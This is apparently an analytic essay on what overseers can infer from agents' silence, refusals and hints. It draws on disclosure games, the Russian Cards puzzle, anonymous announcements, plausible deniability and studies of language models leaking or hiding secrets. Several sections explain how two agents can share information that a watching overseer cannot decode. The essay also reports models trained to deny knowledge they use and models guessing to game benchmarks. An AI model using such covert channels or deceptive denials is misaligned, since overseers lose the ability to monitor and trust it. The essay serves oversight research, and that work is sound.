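Out of 1,000 agents, 500 have no report, and 100 have each score from 1 to 5. Agents with no report count as 3, the average for code that nobody has rated. If only agents with a 1 withhold their reports, the 600 silent agents have an average score of about 2.67, so agents with a 2 would rather stay silent too. Once they do, the average among silent agents falls to about 2.57. Agents with a 3 still do better by showing their reports, so the process stops there.

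The overseer now hears nothing from 700 agents, of which 500 have no report and 200 are hiding a bad score. An agent's silence lowers the probability that it has a report from 50% to 29%, and the overseer can't tell which agents are hiding one. The more likely agents are to have a report, the less silence protects those hiding a bad score.

| Chance that the agent has a report | Scores it withholds | Estimate after silence |
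|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 and 2 | 2.57 |
| 90% | 1 | 1.71 |
| 99% | 1 | 1.10 |
| 100% | 1 | 1.00 |

An agent whose file access is logged resembles Grossman and Milgrom's seller. If the log shows that it opened the report, the overseer can treat its silence as bad news. An agent whose access isn't logged is in Dye's situation, since it could be silent because it never saw a report. Even with logging, the bottom row of the table won't always apply, since an agent might open a file without reading the relevant page. But even at 90%, an agent with a 2 would rather show its report than withhold it.

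Dye's result also requires agents with and without a report to give the same reply. If agents are honest about whether they have one, those without it will say "I don't have a report", and only those with one will say "I'd rather not tell you." The overseer then knows that an agent that refuses has a report, just as it would from a complete access log, and disclosure unravels. An agent hiding a bad score can pass for one without a report only by lying, unless agents without a report also refuse to say whether they have one.

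## Can two agents inform each other while an observer learns nothing?

Two agents can sometimes share what they know without revealing it to an observer who hears every word, if each has private information that helps it interpret what the other says. This is harder than keeping a secret from everyone, which an agent can do by refusing to answer.

### Seven cards

The Russian Cards puzzle comes from the Moscow Mathematics Olympiad of 2000. Anne and Bill each draw three cards from a pack of seven, numbered 0 to 6, and Cath gets the remaining card. Anne and Bill want to tell each other their hands, but they can only speak aloud, and Cath must not find out who holds any of the other six cards. Anne and Bill must tell the truth, and all three players know the rules.

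Suppose Anne holds cards 0, 1 and 2 (written 012), Bill holds 3, 4 and 5, and Cath holds 6. *The case of the hidden hand* (van Ditmarsch, 2004) gives a solution with two statements. Anne says, "My hand is 012, 034, 056, 135 or 246." Bill answers, "Cath has card 6."

Bill can identify Anne's hand because each of the other four hands on her list contains at least one of his own cards. Anne can work out Bill's hand once she knows Cath's card. Cath can rule out only the two hands that contain the 6, so for all she knows, Anne has 012, 034 or 135. Each of the other six cards is in at least one of those hands but not in all three, so she can't tell who holds any of them.

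Anne doesn't know which card Cath has, so her list has to work for every possibility.

| Cath's card | Hands Anne could still have, as far as Cath knows |
|---|---|
| 0 | 135, 246 |
| 1 | 034, 056, 246 |
| 2 | 034, 056, 135 |
| 3 | 012, 056, 246 |
| 4 | 012, 056, 135 |
| 5 | 012, 034, 246 |
| 6 | 012, 034, 135 |

In every row, each card that Cath doesn't hold appears in at least one hand and is missing from at least one. Every hand on the list is needed. For example, if 246 were removed and Cath held the 0, she would know Anne's whole hand.

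An overseer with no cards ends up knowing no more than Cath. It starts with 140 possible deals. Anne's statement reduces these to 20, and Bill's reduces them to three, the same three that Cath considers possible.

Cath does learn something, however. She began with 20 possible deals and now has three. If those are equally likely, the probability that Anne holds the 0 has risen from 50% to 67%. In another solution, from *Keeping secrets with public communication* (Van Ditmarsch, 2002), Anne lists seven hands: 012, 034, 056, 135, 146, 236 and 245. Bill can still identify hers. Cath is left with four hands, and each card appears in exactly two of them, so the probability that Anne holds any particular card stays at 50%. But Cath still learns about combinations of cards. Before Anne spoke, there was a 20% probability that she held both the 0 and the 5, and Cath can now rule that out.

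### When the wish for secrecy leaks

Suppose Anne had said, "I have the 0 or the 1." She has both, so Cath can't have either, and Cath can't work out where any card is from the statement alone. But Cath knows that Anne wants to keep her cards secret. If Anne had the 0 and not the 1, Cath might have held the 1 and would then have learned that Anne had the 0. Anne wouldn't have taken that risk, so Cath can conclude that Anne has both cards.

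The same reasoning can expose the whole deal. In another of van Ditmarsch's examples, Anne says that she has either 012 or none of those three cards. Cath holds the 6, so she knows that Anne has either 012 or 345. If Anne had 345, she couldn't have ruled out that Cath held the 0, in which case Cath would have learned from the statement that Bill had the 1 and the 2. Anne wouldn't have risked that, so Cath can conclude that Anne has 012.

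In both cases, Anne knew that her words alone wouldn't reveal a card to Cath, but Cath could work one out once she took Anne's caution into account. This is an unsuccessful update, which means that announcing a truth makes it false. The same thing happens when someone tells Bob, "There's a butterfly on your head and you don't know it."

For an announcement by Anne to be safe, van Ditmarsch therefore also requires that Cath's ignorance of the other players' cards be common knowledge after Anne makes it. In symbols, Anne's announcement of φ is safe if K_a φ ∧ [K_a φ] C i is true, where i means that Cath doesn't know who holds any of the other six cards and C means "it is common knowledge that". If Cath's ignorance is already common knowledge, she learns nothing more by assuming that Anne wanted to preserve it. Simulatable refusals protect a secret in a similar way, since the listener can know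 the policy behind them without learning anything about the secret.

Cath can also learn from knowing how the conversation is supposed to end, so a vaguer statement from Anne isn't necessarily safer. Suppose Anne adds 245 to her list of five hands. If everyone knows that the exchange will take only two statements, Anne must be sure that her statement lets Bill identify her hand. She couldn't be sure if she held 245 or 246, because Bill might hold 013 and be unable to tell those two hands apart. Cath can therefore rule out both, which leaves 012, 034, 056 and 135. This is the unsafe list of four, and van Ditmarsch shows that Cath can then work out Anne's hand.

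A longer conversation doesn't make the extra hand useful. If Anne had 245 and Bill had 013, he couldn't say "I don't know Cath's card", because Cath would infer that Anne had 245 or 246 and therefore held the 2 and the 4. Van Ditmarsch went through all of Bill's possible replies and found that none led safely to a solution. *Crossing Hands in the Russian Cards Problem* later presented a different opening that leads to a solution with more than two announcements.

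### Ignorance that only insiders can use

The muddy children's statements of ignorance helped an overseer find the answer, but speakers can also learn from such statements while an outsider learns very little. *Group Knowledge of Hypothetical Values* (Baltag and Smets, 2025) describes a puzzle in which Alex, Bob and their sister Daniela each have a secret whole number, which may be 0. Everyone knows that Daniela's number is the difference between her brothers' numbers. An outsider, Eve, is listening.

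Daniela shows Alex her number, and he says he doesn't know Bob's. She then shows it to Bob, who says he doesn't know Alex's. Alex says he now knows Bob's. Eve sees Daniela showing her number each time but can't read it.

Suppose Alex has 1, Bob has 2 and Daniela has 1. Alex knows that Bob has 0 or 2. If Bob had 0, he would have known that Alex had 1, so Alex learns from Bob's "I don't know" that Bob has 2. Bob knows that Alex has 1 or 3. If Alex had 3, he still wouldn't know whether Bob had 2 or 4, so Bob learns from Alex's last remark that Alex has 1.

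Eve learns only that Bob's number is the sum of the other two, and that Alex's is at least as large as Daniela's but less than three times as large. Infinitely many sets of numbers fit these conditions.

If Daniela later reveals that her number is 1, however, Eve has only two possibilities left. Either Alex has 1 and Bob has 2, or Alex has 2 and Bob has 3. Baltag and Smets give the first as the only answer, but the second also fits the conversation. If Alex has 2, Bob must have 1 or 3. If Bob had 1, he would have known Alex's number, because Alex's first remark had ruled out 0 for Alex, so Alex could infer that Bob has 3.

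An overseer should therefore keep old transcripts that it couldn't interpret, since one additional fact may be enough to decode them.

### Who wrote the message?

Sometimes the secret is who made a statement. *Anonymous Public Announcements* (Ågotnes, Galimullin and colleagues, 2025) studies unsigned messages that someone in a group writes on a blackboard. Readers learn that the message is true and that its author knew it. After the message is written, each possibility in the logic is a pair of a world and an author who knows in that world that the message is true.

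A reader's background knowledge can reveal who wrote an anonymous message. If you know that only one person could have known the fact in it, you know who wrote it. If two people could have known the fact, the one who didn't write the message would know that the other did. An author therefore needs at least three people, including herself, who could have known the fact in order to stay anonymous.

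Even when three people know about a fault in a machine, there may be too few of them for anyone to report it anonymously. Suppose Dana, Emil and Farah all know about the fault, but Dana isn't sure that Farah does. Dana stays silent because she and Emil might be the only ones who know, in which case Emil might recognise a message as hers. If Emil and Farah know about her doubt, they can rule her out as the author of any message. That leaves only the two of them, so neither can safely write one.

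Ågotnes and colleagues therefore require three candidates at every level of knowledge. A message is safe if at least three people know it is true, those three each know that at least three people know it, and so on without end. In symbols, if ▲φ means that φ is safe, there must be a group G of three people for whom E_G(φ ∧ ▲φ) holds, meaning that everyone in G knows that φ is both true and safe. This is weaker than common knowledge among three particular people, because the three candidates can differ from one possible world to another.

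After a safe message is sent, it is common knowledge that only the author knows who wrote it. But if everybody knows that authors write only when it is safe, readers also learn that it was safe to write. An overseer who gets an anonymous report of a fault under these conditions can infer that at least three people knew about the fault.

The guarantee assumes that readers don't share what they know with each other. If Dana, Emil and Farah are the only possible authors, and Emil and Farah honestly tell each other that they didn't write the message, both learn that Dana did. Ågotnes and colleagues leave such cases to future work.

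### When the listener acts

Cath knows the rules too, but she can't learn Anne and Bill's secret because she can't see their cards. *Secret Communication with Plausible Deniability* (Cheng, Kim and Tam, 2026) considers an observer who sees every message but doesn't know how the messages are connected.

Suppose a drug trial has either succeeded or failed, with equal probability. A public forecast is right 70% of the time in either case. Someone who knows both the result and the forecast publishes a message, either A or B. Message A appears 70% of the time whether the trial succeeded or failed, so an observer learns nothing about the trial from seeing it. But one investor knows that A appears exactly when the forecast is right. By combining the message with the forecast, she learns the result for certain.

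A message is secret in this sense if its probability doesn't depend on the facts, a definition that goes back to Claude Shannon's work on cryptography. This secrecy protects the pair only while nobody else knows about the connection. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that repeated observations could expose a fixed connection. For example, an observer who later learned the results of many trials could notice that A always accompanied a correct forecast.

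The investor's actions may expose it much sooner. If the forecast predicts failure and she buys shares, the forecast can't be her reason. Cheng and colleagues mention Martha Stewart, who sold all her shares in the drug company ImClone shortly before bad news became public. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, she falsely claimed that she had already agreed to sell if the price fell below $60. If she had, the fall in price, which was public, would have explained the sale.

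Plausible deniability, roughly as Cheng and colleagues define it, requires that whatever the investor does after seeing both messages, some set of preferences would have made it a sensible response to the public forecast alone. The observer doesn't know her actual preferences, but does know that she would keep her shares if she had no news and that better results make her want to own more.

This is enough to determine which actions she can explain.

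| What the public forecast suggests | What the investor can explain |
|---|---|
| Success is more likely | buying or holding |
| Failure is more likely | selling or holding |
| Nothing, because it is equally likely whatever the result | only holding |
| No single direction, such as "the result will be average" | anything |

If the forecast points in one direction, a deniable message can strengthen or weaken it but can't reverse it. In the example, the most informative message that is both secret and deniable would let the investor learn the result 40% of the time, instead of every time. The rest of the time, she would learn only that the forecast would have been the same whatever the result, which leaves her at 50%.

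A similar limit applies when many results are possible. Suppose the trial gets a score from 1 to 10, and higher scores make a favourable forecast more likely. Cheng and colleagues prove that after a favourable forecast, a deniable message can tell the investor at most that the score is on the upper side of some cutoff, for example that it is 6 or more, but not that it is exactly 6 or that it is low. After an unfavourable forecast, the investor learns at most that the score is on the lower side of a cutoff.

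An overseer who watches actions as well as words therefore limits what two agents can secretly tell each other. This doesn't help when the public information favors no particular action, because the listener can then justify whatever it does. It should help more when the overseer knows what the listener wants, because the listener will have fewer plausible explanations for its actions.

### What does deniability protect against?

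Philosophers disagree about what makes a statement deniable. In *The Puzzle of Plausible Deniability*, Peet (2024) discusses a driver, Bassa, whom a police officer stops for speeding. Bassa mentions that he has plenty of cash and asks whether they can settle the matter now. When the officer points out that bribery is illegal, Bassa says he only wanted to pay his fine. In an experiment Peet cites, most people who read a similar conversation thought there was a 99% chance that the driver was offering a bribe. Yet the officer doesn't seem to be in a position to hold Bassa responsible for offering one.

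Alexander Dinges and Julia Zakkou proposed in 2023 that a speaker's deniability depends on how a denial would affect the listener. In the first version of their account, as Peet presents it, a speaker has deniability if the listener would no longer know what the speaker meant after a denial. In the second version, a speaker has deniability if the listener could no longer properly treat what the speaker meant as a reason for an action or an emotion after a denial.

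Peet objects that the officer already expects a denial. Bassa would deny offering a bribe whether or not he had offered one, so his denial has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and shouldn't change her mind. Peet also imagines a nervous speaker who hints at something but would give himself away if he tried to deny it. Dinges and Zakkou's account implies that this speaker has no deniability, even though his words were as deniable as anyone else's.

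According to Peet, the officer never knew that Bassa was offering a bribe. She was justified in being almost certain, but she couldn't rule out that he was one of the few drivers naive enough to think they could pay a fine at the roadside. Peet compares this to a rodeo where only ten of the 1,000 spectators bought tickets. There is a 99% chance that any given spectator sneaked in, but most people think it would be wrong to convict somebody on that basis.

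Berstler argues in *Non-Epistemic Deniability* that speakers can have deniability even when everyone knows what they meant. In one example, Lucy glares at her rival Michael at a faculty meeting and says she knows nobody there would ever breach confidentiality. Michael understands that she is accusing him. But their colleagues tolerate only indirect insults, and social norms forbid him to respond as if she had accused him openly. Similar norms can stop a family from mentioning an uncle's drinking that they all know about. Dinges and Zakkou don't accept that this is deniability.

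Laws can have a similar effect. Berstler cites the American case *Bronston v. United States* (1973), in which a lawyer asked a man whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He answered truthfully that his company had once had one, which falsely suggested that he had never had one himself. Under the resulting rule, prosecutors can't charge somebody with perjury for a misleading suggestion, only for a false assertion.

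Of the three accounts, Peet's is the most useful to an overseer who can act on probabilities, because it separates being confident from being entitled to blame someone. Peet points out that you wouldn't let a neighbour babysit if you had strong statistical evidence that they were a serial killer, even if you didn't know that they had killed anyone. An overseer who is 99% sure that two agents are passing information can likewise restrict their access or inspect their logs, but may need knowledge before accusing or penalising them.

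Dinges and Zakkou's account creates no greater obstacle, because even if a denial stopped the overseer from treating "the agents passed information" as a reason to act, the overseer could still treat "they very probably did" as one. The norms Berstler describes don't bind an overseer who doesn't share them, but they would matter if the overseer's own rules worked the same way, for example by penalising agents for false statements but not for misleading ones.

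Cheng and colleagues' condition doesn't protect an agent from such an overseer either, because it requires only that an innocent explanation exists, however unlikely. Suppose 1,000 investors see a forecast of failure, and 20 of them also have a secret tip. Eighteen of those 20 sell all their shares, and so do 49 of the other 980. Every seller can cite the forecast as the reason, but 27% of the sellers had a tip, compared with 2% of all investors.

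Investors with tips could avoid this suspicion by selling no more often than everyone else. But an overseer who later learned the trial results could still check whether they had timed their sales better.

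## Do language models give away what they are told to withhold?

A language model can obey an instruction to keep a word out of its writing and still let a reader work out the word. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave seven models a secret word, told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The 15 words tested included "violin", "lighthouse", "justice", "copper" and "Tuesday". No story contained its secret word, but when the word was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase and polishes a great lens.

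The researchers then showed a reader two stories written with different secret words and asked which one went with a given word. The reader was normally the same model that had written the stories. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The researchers also ran the test with a stricter instruction that told the writer to avoid any theme or image someone could associate with the secret word.

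| Model | Reader correct, "don't reveal" | Reader correct, "actively hide" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 79.3% | 26.7% |
| Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% |

Under the milder instruction, five of the seven models wrote stories that readers could match to the secret word at rates well above chance. When readers had no list to choose from and up to 20 guesses, Opus 4.6 named the word in 14 of 30 attempts and GPT-5.4 in one.

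### Why a score of 8.8% is a leak

The stricter instruction pushed most scores far below 50%, which reveals as much as scores far above 50% would. GPT-5.4 picked the right story 8.8% of the time, so anyone who always chose the story it rejected would have been right 91.2% of the time.

The low scores come from overcorrection. When Opus 4.6 had to hide "patience", it wrote about a man who throws a plate at a wall, drives at over ninety and smashes a desk. A reader looking for patience then picks the other story.

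Likelihood ratios make the two instructions comparable. At Llama 4's score of 79.3%, the reader picks the right story 3.8 times as often as the wrong one. At GPT-5.4's score of 8.8%, the reader picks the wrong story 10 times as often as the right one, so the story it rejects is usually the right one. GPT-5.4 had the lowest score under the milder instruction but gave away the most under the stricter one.

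An overseer can use this only if it knows which instruction the writer received. If Opus 4.6 was equally likely to have received either, its reader would be right about 52% of the time, and the overseer would learn almost nothing. Telling readers to look for conspicuous absences raised Opus 4.6's accuracy from 25.0% to 59.5% and Grok 4's from 30.3% to 69.8%, but the other four models that tried it stayed below 50%. Across all seven models, readers named the word outright in 45 of 210 attempts under the milder instruction and in two of 210 under the stricter one.

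Sonnet 4.6 leaked information that is visible only when its stories are compared. When it had to actively hide a word, it wrote about a lighthouse in 10 or 11 of its 15 stories, including those for "violin" and "copper". When the word was "lighthouse", it wrote about a hospital waiting room. Only four or five stories lacked a lighthouse, so for someone who had read the other stories, its absence would raise the probability that the secret was "lighthouse" from 1 in 15 to at least 1 in 5.

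These scores are less certain than the number of comparisons suggests, because the test made up to 420 per model but reused the same 15 stories for all of them. GPT-5.4's 41.9% under the milder instruction depends heavily on particular words, since its reader was always right about "entropy" and never about "bracket". Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 did no better than chance when they read the same stories, so GPT-5.4 may have given away very little under that instruction. With no secrecy instruction, GPT-5.4's reader scored 99%.

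### When models leak less

Short jokes scored between 46% and 55%, close to chance. Opus 4.6 told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets, so that joke couldn't help anyone tell those 11 apart.

Opus 4.6 told a joke about a library for the other four secrets, and also every time it had no secret. In this small sample, the atoms joke therefore still revealed that Opus 4.6 was keeping a secret, but not which one. Comparing two secrets couldn't detect this.

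Longer jokes required the models to make more choices, and Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 70% or more on them. With five-paragraph essays, only Llama 4 clearly leaked, scoring 71%.

Small models leaked less than large ones. Holtzman and West found no detectable leakage from Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters (numerical settings learned in training), but the 70-billion version scored 84%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the score rose from 59% at 4 billion parameters to 83–84% at 12 billion and 27 billion. The researchers suggest that larger models respond more to their instructions and can write a wider variety of stories, so a secret can influence more of the choices in a story.

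Some models hid the secret better when the researchers gave them a decoy, a second word to focus on but also not mention. Readers then detected Llama 4's real secret only 51% of the time, about chance, but detected the decoy 71% of the time. DeepSeek V3.2 and Opus 4.6 leaked the real secret 16 to 19 percentage points less, and Sonnet 4.6 hardly changed. An overseer who doesn't know about the decoy could mistake it for the secret.

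These results concern free writing, where a model chooses the setting, the characters and the plot. Unlike "I don't know" in the puzzles, a story about a lighthouse keeper isn't true or false, and it points to the secret only because of the writer's habits. The experiment also used single words as secrets, and a confidential report might leak more or less.

### Withholding the answer but not the scores

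A refusal leaves much less room for such habits, but a system can send other information with it. *TUPLE-Bench* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested nine typed decision models, which choose from a fixed list and return a score for every option. Companies use these scores to decide, for example, when a person should check the choice.

In one of the invented cases, an outside dispatcher is allowed to know that a parcel was late but not whether the cause was a missed transfer or a sorting backlog. The model reads an internal report that points to the cause. It is then told to choose one of 16 possible causes, or "withhold" if the recipient isn't allowed to know the cause. "Withhold" was the right choice in all 1,440 cases.

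A model called Sage chose "withhold" 99% of the time, but in 98% of those responses it gave the true cause the highest score among the other 16 options. Random guessing would find the cause about 6% of the time. Eight of the nine models chose "withhold" at least sometimes, and when they did, the remaining scores identified the cause in 87.5% to 99.9% of cases. The ninth, OpenJev, never withheld and named the correct cause 97% of the time.

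By itself, Sage's "withhold" is close to a simulatable refusal, since the recipient could almost always have predicted it. But the scores depend on the confidential report, so showing them to the recipient leaks information about the report. Showing only the chosen option avoids this leak.

Removing the causes from the list didn't fully stop the models from giving them away. In a second test, the models chose only among four broad categories that the recipient was allowed to know, such as "delay" or "damage". Yang and colleagues trained a program to guess which of two possible causes lay behind each response, so chance was 50%. The program was right 51% to 58% of the time when given only the chosen category, and 63% to 75% of the time when given the full output.

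Deleting the scores would make the output less useful, because the scores improved later decisions on average in every comparison. The researchers instead replaced each set of scores with a standard set that led to the same decisions. The program's success rate then fell to 51–52% for two of the three models tested, and from 69% to 59% for the third.

### What does a model's "I don't know" track?

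The likelihood ratio for "I don't know" is the rate at which a model says it when it lacks the answer, divided by the rate at which it says it when it has the answer. The ratio was 9.5 for the candid agents in the earlier confidential-file example. Recent measurements suggest it is much lower for language models.

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three small commercial models sets of facts and asked whether a conclusion was true, false or "Unknown". The models chose "Unknown" 85.1% of the time when the facts didn't settle the matter, and still chose it 34.5% of the time when they did. The likelihood ratio is about 2.5, so if both kinds of question are equally common, an answer of "Unknown" raises the probability that the facts don't settle the matter from 50% to 71%.

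The researchers then took the questions that had an answer but that the models had answered with "Unknown", and asked them again without that option. The models got about 66% right, where chance would give 50%. If a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly, it knew the answer in about a third of these cases. But a model that was only 66% sure each time would get the same result, and its "Unknown" would have fairly described its uncertainty.

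The models' explanations were less defensible. When Ling and colleagues asked whether the problem was with the model or the question, the models said in at least 94.6% of cases that the question had no answer. This amounts to the second-order statement "you couldn't know", which was false every time and would lead an overseer who believed it to stop looking for an answer that existed.

The question format also strongly affects how often models choose "Unknown". When it was added to ordinary multiple-choice questions with four answers, the same models chose it at most 7.4% of the time. On the true-or-false questions, replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect, and one model wrote that it was using the word "as a placeholder for uncertainty". When a model wrongly chose "Unknown", it did so again on all three repeats in about two thirds of cases.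 Larger models may do better, since instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, increased wrong abstentions in small Gemma models but hardly at all in the larger ones.

Newer and larger models also abstain at very different rates. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, wrote 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, each with an option to abstain. They asked each question in two versions, one that included the right answer and one that replaced it with another wrong answer. The last column of the table is an estimate based on their published scores.

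| Model | Abstains, right answer listed | Abstains, right answer removed | Likelihood ratio | Correct when it answers, right answer listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 1.2 | about 92% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 1.3 | about 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 1.1 | about 59% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 1.6 | about 59% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | about 10 | about 58% |

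For most models, then, an overseer can learn very little from an abstention about whether the right answer is on the list. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol is the exception, but its ratio compares about a dozen abstentions with one. It also answered 98% of the questions that had no right answer listed, so an overseer can infer almost nothing when it does answer.

A low ratio in this test doesn't prove that a model misjudges its own knowledge, because a model that doesn't know the right answer can't notice when that answer isn't listed, and so has no reason to abstain more often. The last column is more informative. When the right answer was listed, Astra answered only 37% of the questions but got about nine in ten of those right, which suggests that it abstained mostly on questions it would otherwise have got wrong.

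Astra probably also withheld many correct answers. If it could have answered 58% of the questions correctly, as Sol did, it abstained on about 41% of the questions it could have got right and 93% of those it couldn't. It was then 2.3 times as likely to abstain on a question it couldn't get right as on one it could, and this likelihood ratio would be lower if Astra could have got more than 58% right. Wilcox and colleagues used automated checks without expert review, so some of the answers counted as right may be wrong.

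### Why models guess

Developers often choose between models by their scores on tests that give no credit for "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, looked at ten popular tests and found that nine scored answers this way. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Developers who select for high scores therefore end up with models that guess.

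Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which summarizes the same research, gives these figures.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

On right answers alone, o4-mini did slightly better than gpt-5-thinking-mini. But it admitted ignorance on only about 1% of the questions it didn't get right, compared with 67% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. When the models did answer, o4-mini was right about a quarter of the time and gpt-5-thinking-mini nearly half the time.

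When an agent guesses instead of saying "I can't tell", the overseer loses a statement it could have used to rule out possibilities. The overseer also has less reason to trust the agent when it says "I know". In the example of the two keys, an agent that guessed "yes, the mail key leaked" would have hidden the payroll leak.

Other kinds of training may add to the problem. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test built on concepts that don't exist, reports that earlier research consistently found models optimised for helpfulness less likely to decline unanswerable questions. It also cites *AbstentionBench* (2025), which found that further training in reasoning makes models worse at abstaining. *AbstentionBench* counts a reply as an abstention if the model says it doesn't know or points out a flaw in the question. An overseer should distinguish between these, because only the first describes the model's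 own information.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for errors in the question itself. If a wrong answer loses three points, a right one earns one and "I don't know" earns nothing, answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above 75%. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) makes t the threshold. "I don't know" would then have a definite meaning, provided the model's confidence is accurate.

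In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested four models on SimpleQA and told them the penalty for a wrong answer. All four abstained more often as the stated penalty rose. But with penalties of three points or more, each model's score was negative, so it would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question.

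The same experiment gives a rough likelihood ratio for Claude Opus 4.5. With no instructions about scoring, the model got 37% of the questions right and 30% wrong, and declined to answer about 33%. When the question said that only correct answers would count, it got 46% right. If the extra 9 points all came from questions it had declined before, it had abstained on about 20% of the questions it could get right and 44% of those it couldn't, a ratio of about 2.3. This is close to the estimates for Astra and the three small models, although each measures something slightly different. If the odds were even beforehand, an abstention makes it 70% likely that the model lacks the answer.

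### Models trained to deny what they know

These ratios come from models that were given no particular reason to hide anything. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One gave advice suited to a woman (or, in another version, to a man), but when a user asked, "what's my gender?", it replied that it had no information about this. A second gave hints about a secret word that it wouldn't state. A third followed coded instructions that it refused to reveal.

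Both versions of the model denied knowing the user's gender, and a model without that information would give the same answer. The denial's likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, so an overseer who saw only the denial would learn almost nothing about the user or about whether the model was hiding something.

The models' other behaviour was much more revealing. For example, health or lifestyle advice that fits only one gender can reveal the user's gender. The researchers also tested several techniques for extracting the secrets, using a smaller model as the auditor. When the trained models were asked direct questions, the best techniques let the auditor uncover the user's gender and the coded instructions more than 90% of the time. Almost none of the techniques worked for the secret word.

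Some techniques examined the model's internal activity instead of its words. They helped the auditor more with ordinary conversations, where the model was using its secret, than with direct questions. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so its internal activity often contains no trace of it.

These models learned to withhold information in one short round of training on made-up examples. A model that learned to conceal something during its normal training might store it in a more scattered form, which the researchers expect would be harder to find.

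## Can language models work out what others' ignorance implies?

A language model that listens to other agents has to track what each of them has seen and work out what their statements imply about facts it can't see itself. Both tasks need theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others know or believe. A theory-of-mind question's order is the number of nested beliefs it asks about. "Where does Amy think the cake is?" is first-order, and "Where does Amy think Ben thinks the cake is?" is second-order.

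Researchers have tested models with logic puzzles, stories and games. Between 2023 and 2026, models scored almost perfectly on some of these tests but failed others that look very similar.

### Familiar puzzles with the names changed

*MindGames* (Sileo and Lernould, 2023) uses dynamic epistemic logic to generate puzzles. Each puzzle describes a few people, what they can see, and some public announcements, then asks whether a statement about somebody's knowledge is true or false. A model checker supplied the right answers. On 20 of these puzzles in May 2023, GPT-3.5 got 12 right and GPT-4 got 14, while random guessing would get about 10. Two language-processing researchers averaged 94% on a larger sample, and most of their mistakes came from confusing "knows whether" with "knows that".

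One of the puzzles GPT-4 got wrong needed almost no deduction. In it, two people in a room with a mirror hear an announcement, made twice, that not everyone's forehead is muddy. GPT-4 said that one of them, Robert, could not know whether everyone's forehead was muddy.

In *Testing the cognitive limits of large language models*, Perez-Cruz and Shin (2024) gave GPT-4 the original Cheryl's Birthday puzzle. It found the answer in all three attempts and explained it differently each time. They then changed the names and replaced the four months, keeping the days and the logic the same. GPT-4 got the answer wrong in two of the next three attempts, and in the other it reached the right answer without sound reasoning. In one attempt it wrote about May and June, which were no longer in the puzzle. It also ruled out October 19 but kept October 15 and 16, although the friend who had been told the month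 couldn't tell the three dates apart.

Perez-Cruz and Shin suspected that GPT-4 had relied on familiar wording all along. They also predicted that models would soon solve the altered puzzle because their article would end up in the training data. A later model's success on that version would therefore be weak evidence that it can work out what others' ignorance implies.

By 2026, the better models no longer failed a puzzle just because its story was unfamiliar. *Beyond Memorization* (Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund, 2026) presents four new stories with the same logic as the muddy children puzzle. In one, a coach tells each gymnast which of the others have reached an Olympic final, announces a minimum number of finalists, and repeatedly asks the gymnasts whether they know their own result. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a large Qwen 3 model solved almost all of these puzzles.

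### When each agent sees something different

Gabay and colleagues also used a partial-view version of the puzzle. Every child usually sees all the others, but in this version a random table determines which foreheads each child can see, and some children can see their own. The researchers created 100 puzzles of each kind and set each one in seven stories, three familiar and four new, for a total of 1,400.

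Each puzzle has ten agents, and the model plays one of them. It reads what everyone said in earlier rounds and must answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know" about its own status. The researchers asked only about the round in which the model's agent could first work out its status, so "I don't know" was always wrong.

| Model | Full view, familiar stories | Full view, new stories | Partial view, familiar stories | Partial view, new stories |
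|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 235B (thinking) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

These scores are macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to the puzzles whose answer is "yes" and those whose answer is "no". On the partial-view puzzles, always answering "yes" would score 0.38, and guessing at random would score about 0.5. Four other models, including GPT-4, did no better than chance on the ordinary muddy children puzzle, so the researchers left them out of the main comparison.

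Two models with the same score can behave very differently. A model that solved a third of the puzzles and said "I don't know" to the rest would also score 0.5, but an overseer could trust every "yes" and "no" it gave.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.04, so it gave hardly any right answers. The format may be partly responsible, because models had to put their answer on the first line and explain it afterwards. A model that doesn't reason before replying therefore had to answer before working anything out.

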